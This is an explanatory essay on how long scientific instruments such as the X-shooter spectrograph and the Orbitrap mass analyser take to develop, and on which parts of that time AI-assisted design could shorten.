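# Where the time goes in developing a scientific instrument, and what AI could shorten

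## The stages of an instrument project and the two kinds of time in them

Scientific instruments, such as microscopes, mass spectrometers, telescopes and particle detectors, are devices built to measure or observe something, often something that no existing device can detect well enough. A new instrument goes through much the same stages in any field. It begins as a concept, which engineers design in detail and simulate to predict how it will behave. Workshops and suppliers then fabricate the parts. The team integrates the tested parts into a working whole, debugging as it goes, and calibrates the instrument to establish how its readings relate to known values, with a stated uncertainty. The last stage is adoption, in which the instrument spreads from its builders to other people who can use it and trust its results. Getting from concept to routine use often takes between six and twenty years.

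### One spectrograph from start to finish

A spectrograph for a large telescope is a fairly ordinary instrument project. It spreads the light of a star or galaxy into its component wavelengths, from which astronomers infer the object's composition, temperature and motion. X-shooter is a spectrograph on the Very Large Telescope (VLT) in Chile, which belongs to the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organisation. It covers wavelengths from the near ultraviolet to the near infrared in one exposure. Its builders describe its history as well as its performance in *X-shooter, the new wide band intermediate resolution spectrograph* (Vernet, Dekker and colleagues, 2011).

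**Concept.** In November 2001 ESO called for proposals for a second generation of VLT instruments. Four groups proposed a spectrograph of this type in 2002. After some discussion, ESO and institutes in Denmark, France, Italy and the Netherlands formed a consortium and carried out a feasibility study. ESO's Council approved the project in December 2003. At this point a project has produced only documents: a scientific case, a rough design, a budget and a list of requirements.

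The step from scientific case to requirements is easier to follow in CUBES, a newer ultraviolet spectrograph for the same telescope. One of the starting questions in *CUBES, the Cassegrain U-Band Efficient Spectrograph* (Genoni, Dekker and colleagues, 2024) is whether the early Universe produced any beryllium. To answer it, astronomers need to measure beryllium in a large number of old stars, many of them faint, using lines near 313 nanometres, where existing spectrographs lose much of the light. The team therefore required that, in a one-hour exposure of a star some forty thousand times too faint for the naked eye, the signal at 313 nanometres be twenty times the noise. CUBES must also have an average resolving power (a wavelength divided by the smallest difference in wavelength the instrument can separate) above 20,000, which at 313 nanometres means separating wavelengths about 0.016 nanometres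 apart. It must weigh no more than 2,500 kilograms because it will hang beneath the telescope.

**Design and simulation.** Engineers work out the optics, structure, electronics and software that will meet those numbers. Some choices also depend on how the work is divided among partners. The X-shooter team considered a single shared slit for its three spectrographs but rejected it, partly because it would have been hard to make the optics efficient and partly because each partner needed a self-contained piece to build.

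A finished design is very specific. *CUBES* (Bissell, Seifert and colleagues, 2026) describes the optics of the CUBES instrument after its last design review. It gives the curvature of the mirrors, the angles of the prism faces to a hundredth of a degree, and the computed sharpness of the spectrum at ten wavelengths, with some margin for errors in manufacture and alignment. The CUBES team has also written a simulator that generates the raw images the detectors should record, so that programmers can tune the data software before any hardware exists.

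**Fabrication.** The X-shooter partners made and tested their components at ten institutes. Most projects also buy specialised parts such as detectors and large lenses from outside firms. Daniel Fabricant, who has built astronomical instruments for decades, warns that a contract gives little protection against delay when a supplier has to remake a part (*What I Wish I had Known When I Began Building Astronomical Instruments*, 2026).

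**Integration and debugging.** The team assembled X-shooter at ESO's headquarters in Garching, Germany, and took measurements there, including how far the spectrum shifted as the instrument tilted. The instrument then went to Chile for commissioning, which means getting an installed instrument to perform as intended where it will be used. ESO's *Release of X-Shooter Commissioning Data* lists four runs at the telescope between November 2008 and May 2009, each about a week long. The first two used only the ultraviolet and visible arms, and the near-infrared arm was added in March. There was another run in September.

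**Calibration.** X-shooter carries lamps filled with gases such as argon, neon and xenon, which emit light at known wavelengths. Astronomers record this light to work out which wavelength falls on each pixel. To calibrate brightness, they observe standard stars whose brightness is already known. This step depends on the weather. When the team observed a distant quasar during commissioning, the sky's transparency varied too much that night to set an accurate absolute brightness scale.

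**Adoption.** X-shooter began regular operation on 1 October 2009, and ESO received about 150 proposals from astronomers for the first observing period. As part of the project, the consortium also delivered the software that astronomers need to turn raw images into calibrated spectra. On other projects this software arrives late, and Fabricant points out that nobody can judge whether an instrument is working until processed data are available. A telescope spectrograph is usually one of a kind, so its users come to it. Adoption of a microscope or a sequencing machine also requires making copies and training people in other laboratories to run them.

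### The reviews that mark the boundaries

The stages overlap in practice, but a project's progress can be dated by a series of formal reviews, at which a panel decides whether the work may go on to the next stage. At the preliminary design review (PDR), the team shows that the overall design can meet the requirements. At the critical design review (CDR), the panel judges whether the detailed design is ready for full fabrication. X-shooter passed these reviews in 2004 and 2006. Two later milestones are delivery, when the customer agrees that the finished instrument may leave the laboratory, and the end of commissioning, when the observatory takes it over.

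The names of the stages and reviews vary. ESO's "final design review" is what many engineers would call a critical design review (CDR). *WMKO Instrument Development Guide Vol. II* (Kassis 2024) sets out the W. M. Keck Observatory in Hawaii's own scheme.

| Event | What has to be shown | Name at ESO | Name at Keck |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDR | The overall design can meet the requirements | Preliminary Design Review | Preliminary Design Review |
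| CDR | The detailed design is ready for full fabrication | Final Design Review | Manufacturing Readiness Reviews of the subsystems, with a Detailed Design Review for some projects |
| Delivery | The complete instrument is fit to ship | Preliminary Acceptance Europe | Pre-Ship Review |
| End of commissioning | The instrument performs at the telescope | Preliminary Acceptance Chile | Operational Readiness Review |

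The reviews also control spending. At Keck, a project can't make major purchases until it passes its PDR, and its technical scope is fixed from then on. The consortium behind MOSAIC, a spectrograph planned for ESO's next telescope, the Extremely Large Telescope (ELT), has added two checks between the final design review and delivery. The first confirms that the parts, tools and procedures are ready for integration, and the second confirms that the assembled instrument is ready for its acceptance tests. Checks before shipment are useful because problems are generally harder and more expensive to fix at the observatory than in Europe, according to a review of several recent VLT projects for ESO (Colless, Cirasuolo and colleagues, 2024).

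### Calendar time and labour time

Calendar time is the time between two dates, whether or not anyone is working. Labour time is the total hours worked by all the people or AI systems on a task. Someone repainting a room might spend three hours on the first coat, let it dry overnight, and spend three hours on the second. The job takes six hours of labour time and more than a day of calendar time.

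Vernet and colleagues report that X-shooter took five years to complete and about 70 person-years of work, an average of fourteen people working full time. Seventy people could not have finished it in one year, because some tasks have to wait for others. A mirror, for example, must be polished before anyone can align it. The calendar time also depends on when one starts counting. X-shooter took nearly eight years from the call for proposals to regular operation.

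The effect of AI on a stage depends more on how its calendar time divides into labour-limited and process-limited time. Labour-limited time is the part that would shrink if skilled work were done faster or by more people. In the painted room, this is the brushwork, which a second painter would roughly halve. Process-limited time is the part that would remain if skilled work were instant and unlimited, such as the time the paint takes to dry, which extra painters would not shorten.

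An instrument project includes many waits that count as process-limited, because faster design work would not shorten them. The CUBES engineers plan to glue their lenses into metal mounts with a silicone that has to cure. The detectors work at 165 kelvin (about −108 °C) and take time to cool. Standard stars are visible only on clear nights. Administrative schedules also cause waits. Keck's science committee considers requests to start an early design phase at its summer meeting, so a team that is ready in August may wait most of a year.

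The line between the two kinds of time can move. An engineer may find a mount that needs no glue, which would remove the curing time. Waiting for a delivery is process-limited for the team that placed the order, but some of the delay may be labour at the supplier, which AI could speed up. So the division describes a project carried out in a particular way, with particular suppliers and rules, rather than what is physically possible.

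### The critical path

A project's finishing date depends on its critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each must wait for the one before. Because many tasks run side by side, AI could shorten the project by less than the sum of the labour-limited time in all its tasks.

Suppose a supplier needs eighteen months to make an instrument's mirrors, programmers need ten months to write its control software, and integration takes a year and cannot start until both are finished. The project lasts thirty months. If AI cuts the programming to one month, the project still lasts thirty months. If instead the mirrors take eight months, integration has to wait for the software and the project lasts twenty-two months, so saving ten months on the mirrors shortens the project by only eight.

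Project managers try to order early the parts with the longest lead time, which is the time between ordering a part and receiving it. The CUBES consortium held separate reviews of its detectors in July 2023 and its main optics in November 2023, roughly a year before its planned final design review, so that it could begin buying them. For MICADO, a camera for the ELT, ESO and the consortium split the final design review itself into four parts, so that sub-units with unfinished designs would not delay the manufacture of the rest, according to *The MICADO first light imager for the ELT* (2024). Keck lets subsystems move into construction at different times for a similar reason. Kassis notes that small teams cannot afford to keep paying staff who are waiting for another subsystem's design to be finished.

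How much time faster design would save a project depends on arrangements like these. If the optical design of a spectrograph took a week instead of a year, the team could order the lenses much earlier. Polishing them would take as long as before, but if the lenses were on the critical path, the whole project would finish earlier by the same amount.

### The build-test cycle

A critical path drawn up at the start of a project assumes that the hardware will work. Often it doesn't, and the project then goes through one or more build-test cycles. In each cycle, the team builds or changes hardware, tests it, finds what is wrong and decides what to change next. If later tasks have to wait for a cycle to finish, it adds its length to the critical path.

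With its slit closed, X-shooter's near-infrared arm was very dark, and the team expected stray light inside the instrument to be two to three times fainter than the night sky. At the telescope, however, the background was three to five times brighter than the sky in two of the infrared bands. The team went through all the commissioning data and found that the excess grew with the width of the slit and the temperature of the surroundings. This suggested that heat radiation at longer wavelengths was reflecting off the detector into the camera and coming back as a diffuse glow. The team considered a baffle to block the unwanted light or a cold filter in front of some of the slits. They chose the filter and designed two new slits to carry it, although astronomers using those slits would lose the longest wavelengths. The new slits had still not been fitted when the X-shooter paper appeared in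 2011, more than two years after the near-infrared arm first went on the telescope.

A round like this takes both kinds of time. Analysing the data and choosing the remedy are skilled work that AI could in principle do in hours. But the team could discover the link with temperature only from data taken on warmer and colder nights. The slits sit inside a vacuum vessel at 105 kelvin, so replacing them means warming the vessel, opening it, pumping out the air and cooling everything down again.

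Another way to save time is to avoid the round altogether. A good enough simulation of stray light might have shown the reflection before anyone built the camera. Better design work could therefore remove some process-limited time without speeding up any physical process, provided the designers can foresee the fault. Fabricant's advice to test each subsystem before integration and to take odd noises seriously applies to faults they did not foresee.

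### Would faster design bring instruments sooner?

If AI supplied as much skilled design and analysis as any instrument project could use, at many times human speed, instruments might arrive in a tenth of the time, a speed-up factor of 10 (the old duration divided by the new one). Or the slowest physical stage might still determine how long a project takes. The outcome depends on how much of the critical path is limited by labour, how many build-test cycles better design would prevent, and whether builders could avoid the remaining delays with different materials, suppliers or rules.

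How far instrument projects can be shortened matters for some large forecasts about AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI able to substitute for human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, though they expect less explosive progress where experiments are slow or expensive. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, credits much of the progress in biology to a small number of broad tools and techniques, such as advanced microscopes, and thinks such discoveries could come ten times as often with many more talented researchers. He also expects the speed of hardware, and of experiments that must follow one another, to set a minimum time that more intelligence may not reduce. A new instrument needs ingenuity, but somebody also has to build and test the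 hardware in sequence. At X-shooter's pace, only one such project fits into a decade, from call to regular use. In a field where each generation of instruments depends on what the last one found, a century of progress would fit into ten years only if projects became shorter by roughly the same factor.

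## Measuring where the time went in past projects

X-shooter took five years or nearly eight, depending on the starting date. Before estimating how much time AI could have saved on a past project, we need to choose a start and an end, find out what delayed the team in between, and apply the same rules to every project compared.

### Choosing the dates

A project's start can be counted from the idea, the first proposal, the first funding or the beginning of preliminary design. The earliest documented date is the most useful, with the later ones noted beside it. Ideas are hard to date because inventors often reconstruct them from memory, but proposals and patent applications carry a date. Space agencies tend to count from the beginning of preliminary design, which leaves out the time a team spends working out its concept and looking for money, and AI might speed up some of that work too.

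The choice of start date can change which of two plans looks faster. In *Instrument Schedule Delays*, Bitten and Mahr simulated a space mission whose instruments and spacecraft start development together. Late instruments delayed the mission by 12.4 months on average. Starting the instruments 18 months before the spacecraft cut the average delay to 0.3 months. The second plan is a year shorter if counted from the start of work on the spacecraft, but about six months longer if counted from the start of work on the instruments. Bitten and Mahr still prefer it because it avoids paying a large spacecraft team to wait.

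The end of development can be set at delivery, the first data, or the first result published by people who did not build the instrument. Delivery is easy to date because someone signs for the instrument, but an instrument can pass its acceptance tests and still be hard to use. The first data show only that it works for its builders. The first outside result comes closest to the start of routine use, but measuring to that point also counts the time the outside users spent on their own research.

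Between these dates, a project's history needs as many dated milestones as possible, such as reviews, orders, arrivals of parts and the first complete test. *History and Logic Model* (Robbins, Schmidt and White, 2020) describes a good scheme for instruments managed by NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Project staff record the schedule and budget at the initial study, the requirements review, the preliminary design review, the critical design review, delivery and commissioning. At each point they compare the current dates with the earlier commitments and ask why they differ. Comparing only the first plan with the outcome would not show when the team learned that it was late.

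Waits for money and waits for staff need separate entries, because AI might end a wait for a scarce optical designer but would not make a funding committee meet sooner.

### Dividing stages that overlap

Suppose an instrument needs 12 months of design, 30 months for a supplier to fabricate its detector, and 8 months of machining. By month 6, the team knows enough to order the detector, which arrives at month 36. Machining has to wait for the complete design, so it runs from month 12 to month 20. Integration can begin at month 36, although the three stages add up to 50 months.

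If AI did the design ten times faster, in 1.2 months instead of 12, it would save 15% of the 36 months. Only the first half of the design was on the critical path, because the detector order depended on it. That half would shrink from 6 months to 0.6, so the detector would arrive 5.4 months earlier. Finishing the second half sooner would only leave the machined parts on a shelf for 21 months instead of 16. Estimating the saving from design's 24% share of the 50 months would give 22%, which is too high.

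The solution is to assign each month to the task that was holding up integration at the time. In this example, design accounts for 6 months, the detector for 30, and machining for none. Doing this for a real project requires knowing which tasks depended on which, as well as their dates. A team might have ordered its detector at month 6 because the design was far enough along, or because funding arrived that month. If the team was waiting for funding, faster design would not have saved any time.

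### One instrument, two years or sixteen

The Orbitrap is a mass analyser, the part of a mass spectrometer that sorts electrically charged molecules (ions) by mass. The ions circle a spindle-shaped electrode and swing back and forth along it at a frequency

ω = √(k / (m/q)),

where *m/q* is the ion's mass divided by its charge and *k* describes the electric field. An ion with four times the mass-to-charge ratio swings half as fast, so measuring the frequency gives the ratio. The most precise analysers of the 1990s needed a large superconducting magnet, and the Orbitrap does not.

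The Orbitrap's inventor, Alexander Makarov, has described its development several times. In *Orbitrap journey* (Makarov 2019), he traces the idea back to his diploma work in Russia, when he tried to use the same kind of electric field in another type of analyser. The first firm date is 31 March 1995, the date of the British patent application from which *Mass spectrometer* (Makarov 2003), a European application, claims priority.

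In *Orbitrap Against All Odds*, Makarov recounts developing the trap after he joined HD Technologies, a small start-up in Manchester, in 1996. Contract work filled the week, so he worked on the trap at weekends. In the autumn he explained the principle to his colleagues, who kept finding problems with it. A government grant of about £50,000 then gave the project a deadline and some dedicated working hours. The team built a first prototype but never tested it, because by then they knew they had the wrong electronics. They obtained their first spectra in October 1998 and presented the analyser at a conference in Dallas in 1999. The American company Thermo bought HD Technologies in January 2000, moved the project to Bremen in July 2002 and launched the first commercial instrument in June 2005.

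It is less clear when outsiders first got a result. *Parts per million mass accuracy on an Orbitrap mass spectrometer* (Olsen, de Godoy and colleagues, 2005) reported very accurate measurements of protein fragments, but four of its ten authors, including Makarov, came from the manufacturer. *Identification of 491 proteins in the tear fluid proteome*, a biological study from August 2006, is a clearer marker because it used the commercial instrument. A possible marker for wider use is *Q Exactive, a benchtop quadrupole Orbitrap mass spectrometer* (2011), which introduced a smaller model.

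Years elapsed, by choice of start and end:

| Start | First spectra (October 1998) | Commercial launch (June 2005) | Tear study (August 2006) | Benchtop model (June 2011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent application (March 1995) | 3.5 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 16.2 |
| Principle explained to colleagues (autumn 1996) | 2 | 8.7 | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| Purchase by Thermo (January 2000) | – | 5.4 | 6.6 | 11.4 |

By the rules above, the best single figure is 11.4 years, from the patent application to the tear study. One could also argue for two years if the question is only how fast a small team can show that an idea works, or for sixteen years if the question is about ordinary laboratories.

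Elapsed time is also a poor measure of effort. Makarov guesses that the project was about 1% of the way to the first commercial instrument at the time of the Dallas talk, although 42% of the time between the patent application and the launch had passed. For much of that early period, one physicist was working through a stack of formulae at weekends. The company could not afford another physicist, but AI that did the calculations on weekdays could have shortened the period considerably.

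After 1999 the limits were different. The prototype worked only with pulses of ions knocked loose by a laser, but most users needed electrospray, a method that turns dissolved molecules into a continuous stream of ions. *Orbitrap* (2020), an interview with Makarov in the Russian trade journal Лаборатория и производство, reports that coupling the trap to a continuous source took more than five years. The launch came about six years after the talk, so this work was probably on the critical path for most of that time. The team ran a safer approach and a riskier one side by side, and the safer one failed several times. It is hard to tell how much of this time AI could have saved, because Makarov doesn't record how long each attempt spent in design, in the workshop and on the test bench.

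The electrodes could easily have held up the project too. A nearby workshop had made the first set on a brand-new lathe, and for years nobody could make another set that worked. The first set was good, so experiments continued while the team struggled with the machining. With slightly worse luck, the machining problem would have stopped the project from 1998 onwards, and a breakdown of its calendar time would look quite different.

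These details come mostly from one man's memory, and his accounts are sometimes inconsistent. In two of them, the trap's resolving power, a measure of how finely it separates neighbouring masses, had reached 150,000 by the Dallas conference. In the third, it was about 47,000 at the conference and reached 150,000 only by the time he submitted the paper. The Russian interview also dates the first results to October 1988, ten years too early. Patents, product launches and published papers provide more reliable dates.

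Measured development time also depends on what counts as a new instrument. *First 20 Years of Orbitrap Mass Spectrometry as the Mainstream Analytical Technique* (Makarov, 2026) reports that Thermo released upgraded Orbitrap instruments in 2007 and 2009. Counting each as a separate project would suggest that a mass spectrometer takes two years to develop, but these models reused an analyser that had taken ten years.

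### The NASA record

Single histories are vivid but may be unusual. The most useful collection of schedules covers instruments on NASA spacecraft. Ringler, Chapman and colleagues (2011), in *Instrument Schedule Delays Potential Impact on Mission Development Cost for Recent NASA Projects*, compared planned and actual dates, taking the plans from the start of preliminary design. Bitten and Mahr reprint their averages, which are in months:

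| Stage | Planned | Actual | Overrun | Share of actual time | Share of overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of preliminary design to PDR | 8.3 | 9.1 | 0.8 | 21% | 8% |
| PDR to CDR | 8.8 | 10.9 | 2.1 | 26% | 20% |
| CDR to delivery | 15.1 | 22.6 | 7.5 | 53% | 72% |
| Total | 32.2 | 42.6 | 10.4 | 100% | 100% |

More than half of the time, and nearly three-quarters of the overrun, came after CDR.

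The study covers 86 instruments on 32 missions, but its overall figure of 22.6 months from CDR to delivery is almost certainly based on only 44 of them. Its charts of that time by mass and by type of instrument each include 44 instruments, and their weighted averages match the overall figure.

The split between the stages is fairly stable across types of instrument. Cameras, telescopes and other passive optical instruments averaged 45 months, with 55% of that time after CDR. Instruments that measure mass averaged 32 months, with 47% after CDR. The share for X-ray and laser instruments was also around 55%, though the laser figure is based on two instruments. Overruns vary much more. Instruments lighter than 10 kilograms took 15 months from CDR to delivery against a planned 14, while those between 100 and 500 kilograms took 31 months against a planned 15. Overruns also vary widely within a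 weight class. Instruments of 10 to 50 kilograms overran by an average of 7.8 months from start to delivery, with a range of almost nothing to 15.5 months within one standard deviation.

The NASA Instrument Capability Study, an earlier survey that NASA commissioned in 2007, also found that delays were common. It questioned 71 managers about 41 instruments. About 60% of the instruments were late by five months or more, and about 70% went over budget by at least a quarter, according to Robbins and colleagues. The study recommended that managers hold one and a half to two months of spare time for each year of work, up from the customary one month. For a 32-month plan, that is four or five months, about half the average overrun that Ringler and colleagues found.

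Milestone records assign a delay to the stage in which the team discovers the fault, so design may cause more of the delay than these records show. If an engineer misjudges how a mount will shrink in the cold, and a test reveals the mistake a year later, the repair counts as time after CDR. Bitten and Mahr note that instrument problems usually surface late, when they are hard to work around, but can't say how many began as design errors. A better record would list both the stage in which the team found each fault and the stage in which it arose. Without the second entry, we can't tell how much of the 7.5 months of overrun after CDR better design could have prevented.

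An end date at delivery also leaves out the time between an instrument's delivery and its launch. Joumier, Freaner and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of ESA and NASA Acquisition Approaches*, found that 32 NASA missions took an average of 64 months from the start of preliminary design to launch, against a plan of about 50. The samples overlap but aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that a typical instrument launches well over a year after delivery. An older study, summarised by the National Academies in *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References*, found that the largest percentage delays came after integration and testing of the spacecraft had begun.

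The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has newer figures for whole missions. Its *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026) covers 18 large projects in development, only two of which reported a new delay over the previous year, of one month each. These figures leave out delays from earlier years, so they look much better than the older record. One of the two delayed projects was NISAR, a radar satellite built with India. It launched in July 2025, more than two and a half years after its original date.

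NISAR's last delays came mostly from outside its own engineering. After another Indian mission's launch failed, the Indian space agency had to make sure that NISAR's rocket did not have the same fault. After NISAR launched, a lapse in government funding contributed to a two-month extension of commissioning. Designing the radar faster would not have shortened either delay. NASA also lost nearly 22% of its civil servants in 2025, and 25 of its 36 major projects have reported effects. AI could take over some of the lost work.

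### Telescope instruments and the people who build them

Instruments for ground-based telescopes seem to take longer. Smee and Hill (2021), in *Ground-Based Astronomical Instrumentation Development in the United States*, estimate that an instrument for a telescope with an eight-metre mirror realistically takes at least six years, and say that eight to ten is not unheard of. They expect instruments for the next generation of telescopes, with mirrors of around thirty metres, to take at least ten years. Two of these instruments, the spectrographs HARMONI and G-CLEF, are expected to take twenty.

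Smee and Hill count from the start of conceptual design to commissioning, while the NASA average of three and a half years runs from preliminary design to delivery, so the comparison doesn't show that building for space is quicker. Smee and Hill's figures are also the judgement of two experienced builders rather than averages from projects with recorded dates, and those for the largest telescopes are forecasts. X-shooter took nearly eight years, which is within their range.

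Smee and Hill's informal census of eleven university groups, which make up much of the American instrument-building community, found 116.5 full-time posts. The largest group, at Caltech, had 26.5. HARMONI alone needs about 600 person-years by current estimates, which would occupy everyone in the census for about five years. Two-thirds of the posts in the census depended on temporary funding. Smee and Hill warn that people in such posts start looking for their next job as a project nears its end, when losing them would do the most harm. Smee and Hill also describe a shortage of suppliers for some specialised parts.

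So some of the time these projects take is probably spent waiting for people. AI could relieve the shortage in optical design, structural analysis and software if it does those jobs well. It would help less with the skilled machinists and technicians whom Smee and Hill consider just as important. The size of this effect is a guess, because their census doesn't divide the posts by skill and they don't estimate how much sooner a fully staffed project would finish.

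### Gaps and biases in the records

The biggest weakness of using milestone dates here is that the period from CDR to delivery mixes fabrication, debugging and calibration. Two instruments could each take 22 months over this period for different reasons. One team might wait 18 months for a detector and then assemble everything without trouble, while the other might have its parts after six months and spend the rest looking for a source of electrical noise. Their milestone dates would be identical, but AI that is good at diagnosing faults would help only the second team. The period before CDR also includes more than design work, because teams often build prototypes and place early orders for components with long delivery times, as the CUBES consortium planned to do for its detectors.

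Another problem with overruns is that they depend on the plan as much as on the work. According to Smee and Hill, builders competing for grants usually submit schedules that assume nothing will go wrong. A stage can therefore show a large overrun just because the proposal allowed too little time for it. Actual durations are a safer basis than overruns for estimating what AI could save.

Space projects are also unusually cautious, since nobody can repair most instruments after launch. A manufacturer of laboratory equipment can ship a product and fix it later. Makarov recounts that demand for the first Orbitrap instruments outran the small team supporting them. Production sometimes stopped while the team searched for the cause of a fault, and in 2008 Thermo had to recall a significant number of the cells in which ions are broken up. Later models became contaminated after months of heavy use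 and needed upgrades in customers' laboratories. NASA would have done much of this debugging before delivery, so the Orbitrap's ten years to market would have been longer under NASA's rules.

Some of the caution may be optional. A mission to another planet has to leave when the planets are in the right positions, and missing the date can mean a long wait. Joumier and colleagues found that NASA's planetary missions overran by 16% on average, while its other science missions overran by about 40%. For the European Space Agency (ESA), the figures were 9% for planetary missions and between 39% and 48% for the rest. The researchers suggest that a clear and urgent date shared by everyone helps control the schedule. If they are right, a firmer deadline would shorten other missions without any AI, because part of their calendar time is neither skilled work nor a physical process.

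The data on individual instruments make this less certain. In the sample of Ringler and colleagues, instruments for planetary missions overran their schedules by 30%, the same as instruments for Earth orbit. They took less time, 36 months against 47, but they had also been planned to take less. Perhaps the planetary mission teams made up for late instruments by shortening the work after delivery or by using spare time in the schedule. They may also have chosen simpler or more mature instruments because they knew the launch could not wait.

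Abandoned projects are mostly missing from the data. Joumier and colleagues deliberately left out missions that failed, and a study of delivery dates can include only delivered instruments. GAO's annual table lists an electric-aircraft project that NASA has cancelled among those with no change in schedule. Projects that leave the list also distort the totals. In one year, the portfolio's combined delay rose by 11 months because two projects that had been ahead of schedule dropped out, even though the projects' own schedule changes added up to a one-month reduction in delay.

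The Orbitrap nearly became one of the missing cases. In November 1999, hours before Thermo's scientists arrived for a demonstration, Makarov found a short circuit inside the sealed vacuum chamber. He had no time to open the chamber and pump it out again, so he shook it until the wires moved apart, and the demonstration went well. Projects that had similar problems and worse luck don't appear in any average. The surviving projects understate how often fabrication sets the limit if many of the others failed because a part could not be made, and they understate how much AI could help if the others failed because the money ran out while a small team was still calculating.

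The NASA instruments are also old, all from missions launched by 2011, and the evidence for bench instruments is even thinner because companies rarely publish their development schedules. In Technology Networks' *The Evolution of Proteomics*, Makarov says that each innovation in mass spectrometry now takes longer because the instruments need ever larger teams and far more software. This is one manufacturer's impression, but it suggests that the Orbitrap's successors may take longer than the ten years it took to reach the market.

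Almost nobody records how long adoption takes. NASA's instrument data stop when the instrument reaches the spacecraft, and Smee and Hill's durations stop at commissioning. That matters little for a one-off spectrograph, but for the Orbitrap, the six years from commercial launch to the benchtop model were more than a third of the time from the patent application to that model. In 2023, with more than ten thousand instruments in use, Makarov told The Analytical Scientist that he still wanted the technology to become a routine method in clinics.

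## Concept, design and simulation

The work before the critical design review (CDR) took almost half of the average NASA instrument's development time and more than half of X-shooter's. AI has its best chance of saving time here, because most of the work happens on computers and mainly produces documents. But the calendar time also includes waiting for committees, agreement between partners, and tests of parts that nobody has used before.

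### From a scientific aim to an approved design

The team starts by turning its scientific aim into numerical requirements, as the CUBES team did for beryllium. In a fairly short calculation, an astronomer estimates how much of a star's light will reach the detector and compares it with the noise. Agreeing on the requirements takes longer because they conflict. Spreading the light more finely raises the resolving power but leaves less light in each pixel, so astronomers who study faint objects may want a different instrument from those who study narrow spectral lines. For X-shooter, about two years passed between the call for proposals and the Council's approval. AI could have shortened the feasibility study, but the partners would still have had to agree on what to build and who would build which part.

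Designers then choose a layout, meaning which main components to use and how to arrange them. Most of the time in this step goes to thinking, and designers usually start from an arrangement that has worked before. But if a layout relies on an unproven part, such as a new mirror coating, someone has to make and test a sample before the team can commit to the design. For the largest instruments, this research can take many years. Zoccheddu, Qasim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Physics Instrument Design*, point out that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, followed decades of conceptual studies and more than ten years of intensive design and development. Many of its components needed entirely new technologies.

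Next, engineers simulate the layout. Optical software traces rays of light through the lenses, and particle physicists use the program Geant4 to follow simulated particles as they lose energy in a detector. Describing the instrument to the program and checking the results are skilled work. The rest is computing time, which can range from seconds to weeks. It is process-limited, but faster software can reduce it, and writing that software is skilled work.

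No workshop makes a part exactly as drawn, so engineers also set tolerances, the largest errors they will accept in each dimension. Suppose 25 independent errors contribute equally to the blur in an image, and the total must stay below 10 micrometres. In the worst case all the errors add up, and each could contribute only 0.4 micrometres. But random errors partly cancel, and the typical total for 25 errors of size *b* is √(25*b*²) = 5*b*, so each can contribute 2 micrometres. Making tolerances five times looser can make a part much easier to manufacture. For a complicated instrument, engineers simulate many imperfect copies with random errors in every part and count how many still meet the requirements. This step requires computing time and knowledge of what suppliers can achieve.

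Producing the drawings is almost entirely labour-limited. Engineers specify every part's dimensions, material and tolerances, and check that the parts fit together. AI can already do some of this work. In a case study in *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), physicists at the University of Maryland used AI agents to turn a published concept for a microwave waveguide into a design that was ready to fabricate and met the constraints of their experiment. However, a waveguide is a single component, and a large spectrograph has many.

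The last step, passing the reviews, depends on other people's decisions. Panel members have to read the documents, find a date to meet and wait for answers to their questions. AI could help them check a design, but it would not make them free to meet any sooner. The team can usually keep working in the meantime, though it may have to delay major purchases.

The team goes through most of these steps several times. The tolerance analysis may show that nobody can make one of the mirrors accurately enough, so the engineers have to change the layout or persuade the astronomers to relax a requirement. AI that could redo the simulation, tolerances and drawings within a day of each change would save much more time than AI that helped with only one of them.

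It would also help teams design the hardware and the data software together. Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, explain that teams traditionally finish the hardware design before tuning the software, and can therefore miss the best combination. For example, reducing one kind of noise in a detector might increase another, so the best hardware depends on which kind the software can handle better.

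### How automated design works

Automated design needs a layout described by adjustable numbers, a simulator, a score and a method of searching for better designs. One of the test problems that Zoccheddu and colleagues used is a simple example. In a magnetic spectrometer, tracking stations on either side of a magnet record where a charged particle passes, and the bend in its path gives its momentum. A design consists of the position of each station and the fineness of its pixels, within a fixed budget. The simulator sends particles through the design at two energies, 10 and 100 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). The score at the lower energy is

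*S* = −3 × [95 − min(*e*, 95) + max(*r*, 3) − 3],

where *e* is the percentage of particles whose measured momentum is between half and twice the true value, and *r* is the momentum resolution in percent, with lower values being better. The best possible score is zero, which a design reaches when *e* is at least 95 and *r* is at most 3. A design with *e* = 90 and *r* = 5 scores −21. Another with *e* = 93 and *r* = 6 scores −15, so the search would prefer it.

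The formula gives a percentage point of efficiency the same weight as a percentage point of resolution, and it gives no credit for exceeding the targets. Somebody had to choose those rules, and in a real project, astronomers or physicists with different interests would argue about them. Automated design therefore still requires negotiation over requirements. It may require more, because a search needs an exact weight for each goal, and a committee might prefer to leave the weights vague.

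Once the score exists, a program proposes a design, simulates it, scores it and changes it, repeating this thousands or millions of times. Mario Krenn, a physicist now at the University of Tübingen, started doing this as a student in Vienna, when his group could not work out how to arrange its optical components to produce the quantum effects it wanted. According to the University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, he wrote a search program in a few hours, left it running and found a proposed solution the next morning.

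Krenn and an international team reviewed the method in *Nature* in September 2026. Adrien (2026) reports in *L’IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues* that researchers have used it for quantum optics, particle detectors, neutrino antennas and gravitational-wave detectors. In several cases, the computer's designs matched or beat those of specialists, and laboratories have built some of them. People still choose the scientific question, the practical limits and the score used to judge the designs.

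### New layouts for gravitational-wave detectors

The most ambitious published example concerns gravitational waves, which slightly stretch space in one direction while squeezing it in another. The LIGO detectors in the United States look for these waves by sending laser light along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for layouts that would detect fainter waves than Voyager, a planned successor to the current detectors.

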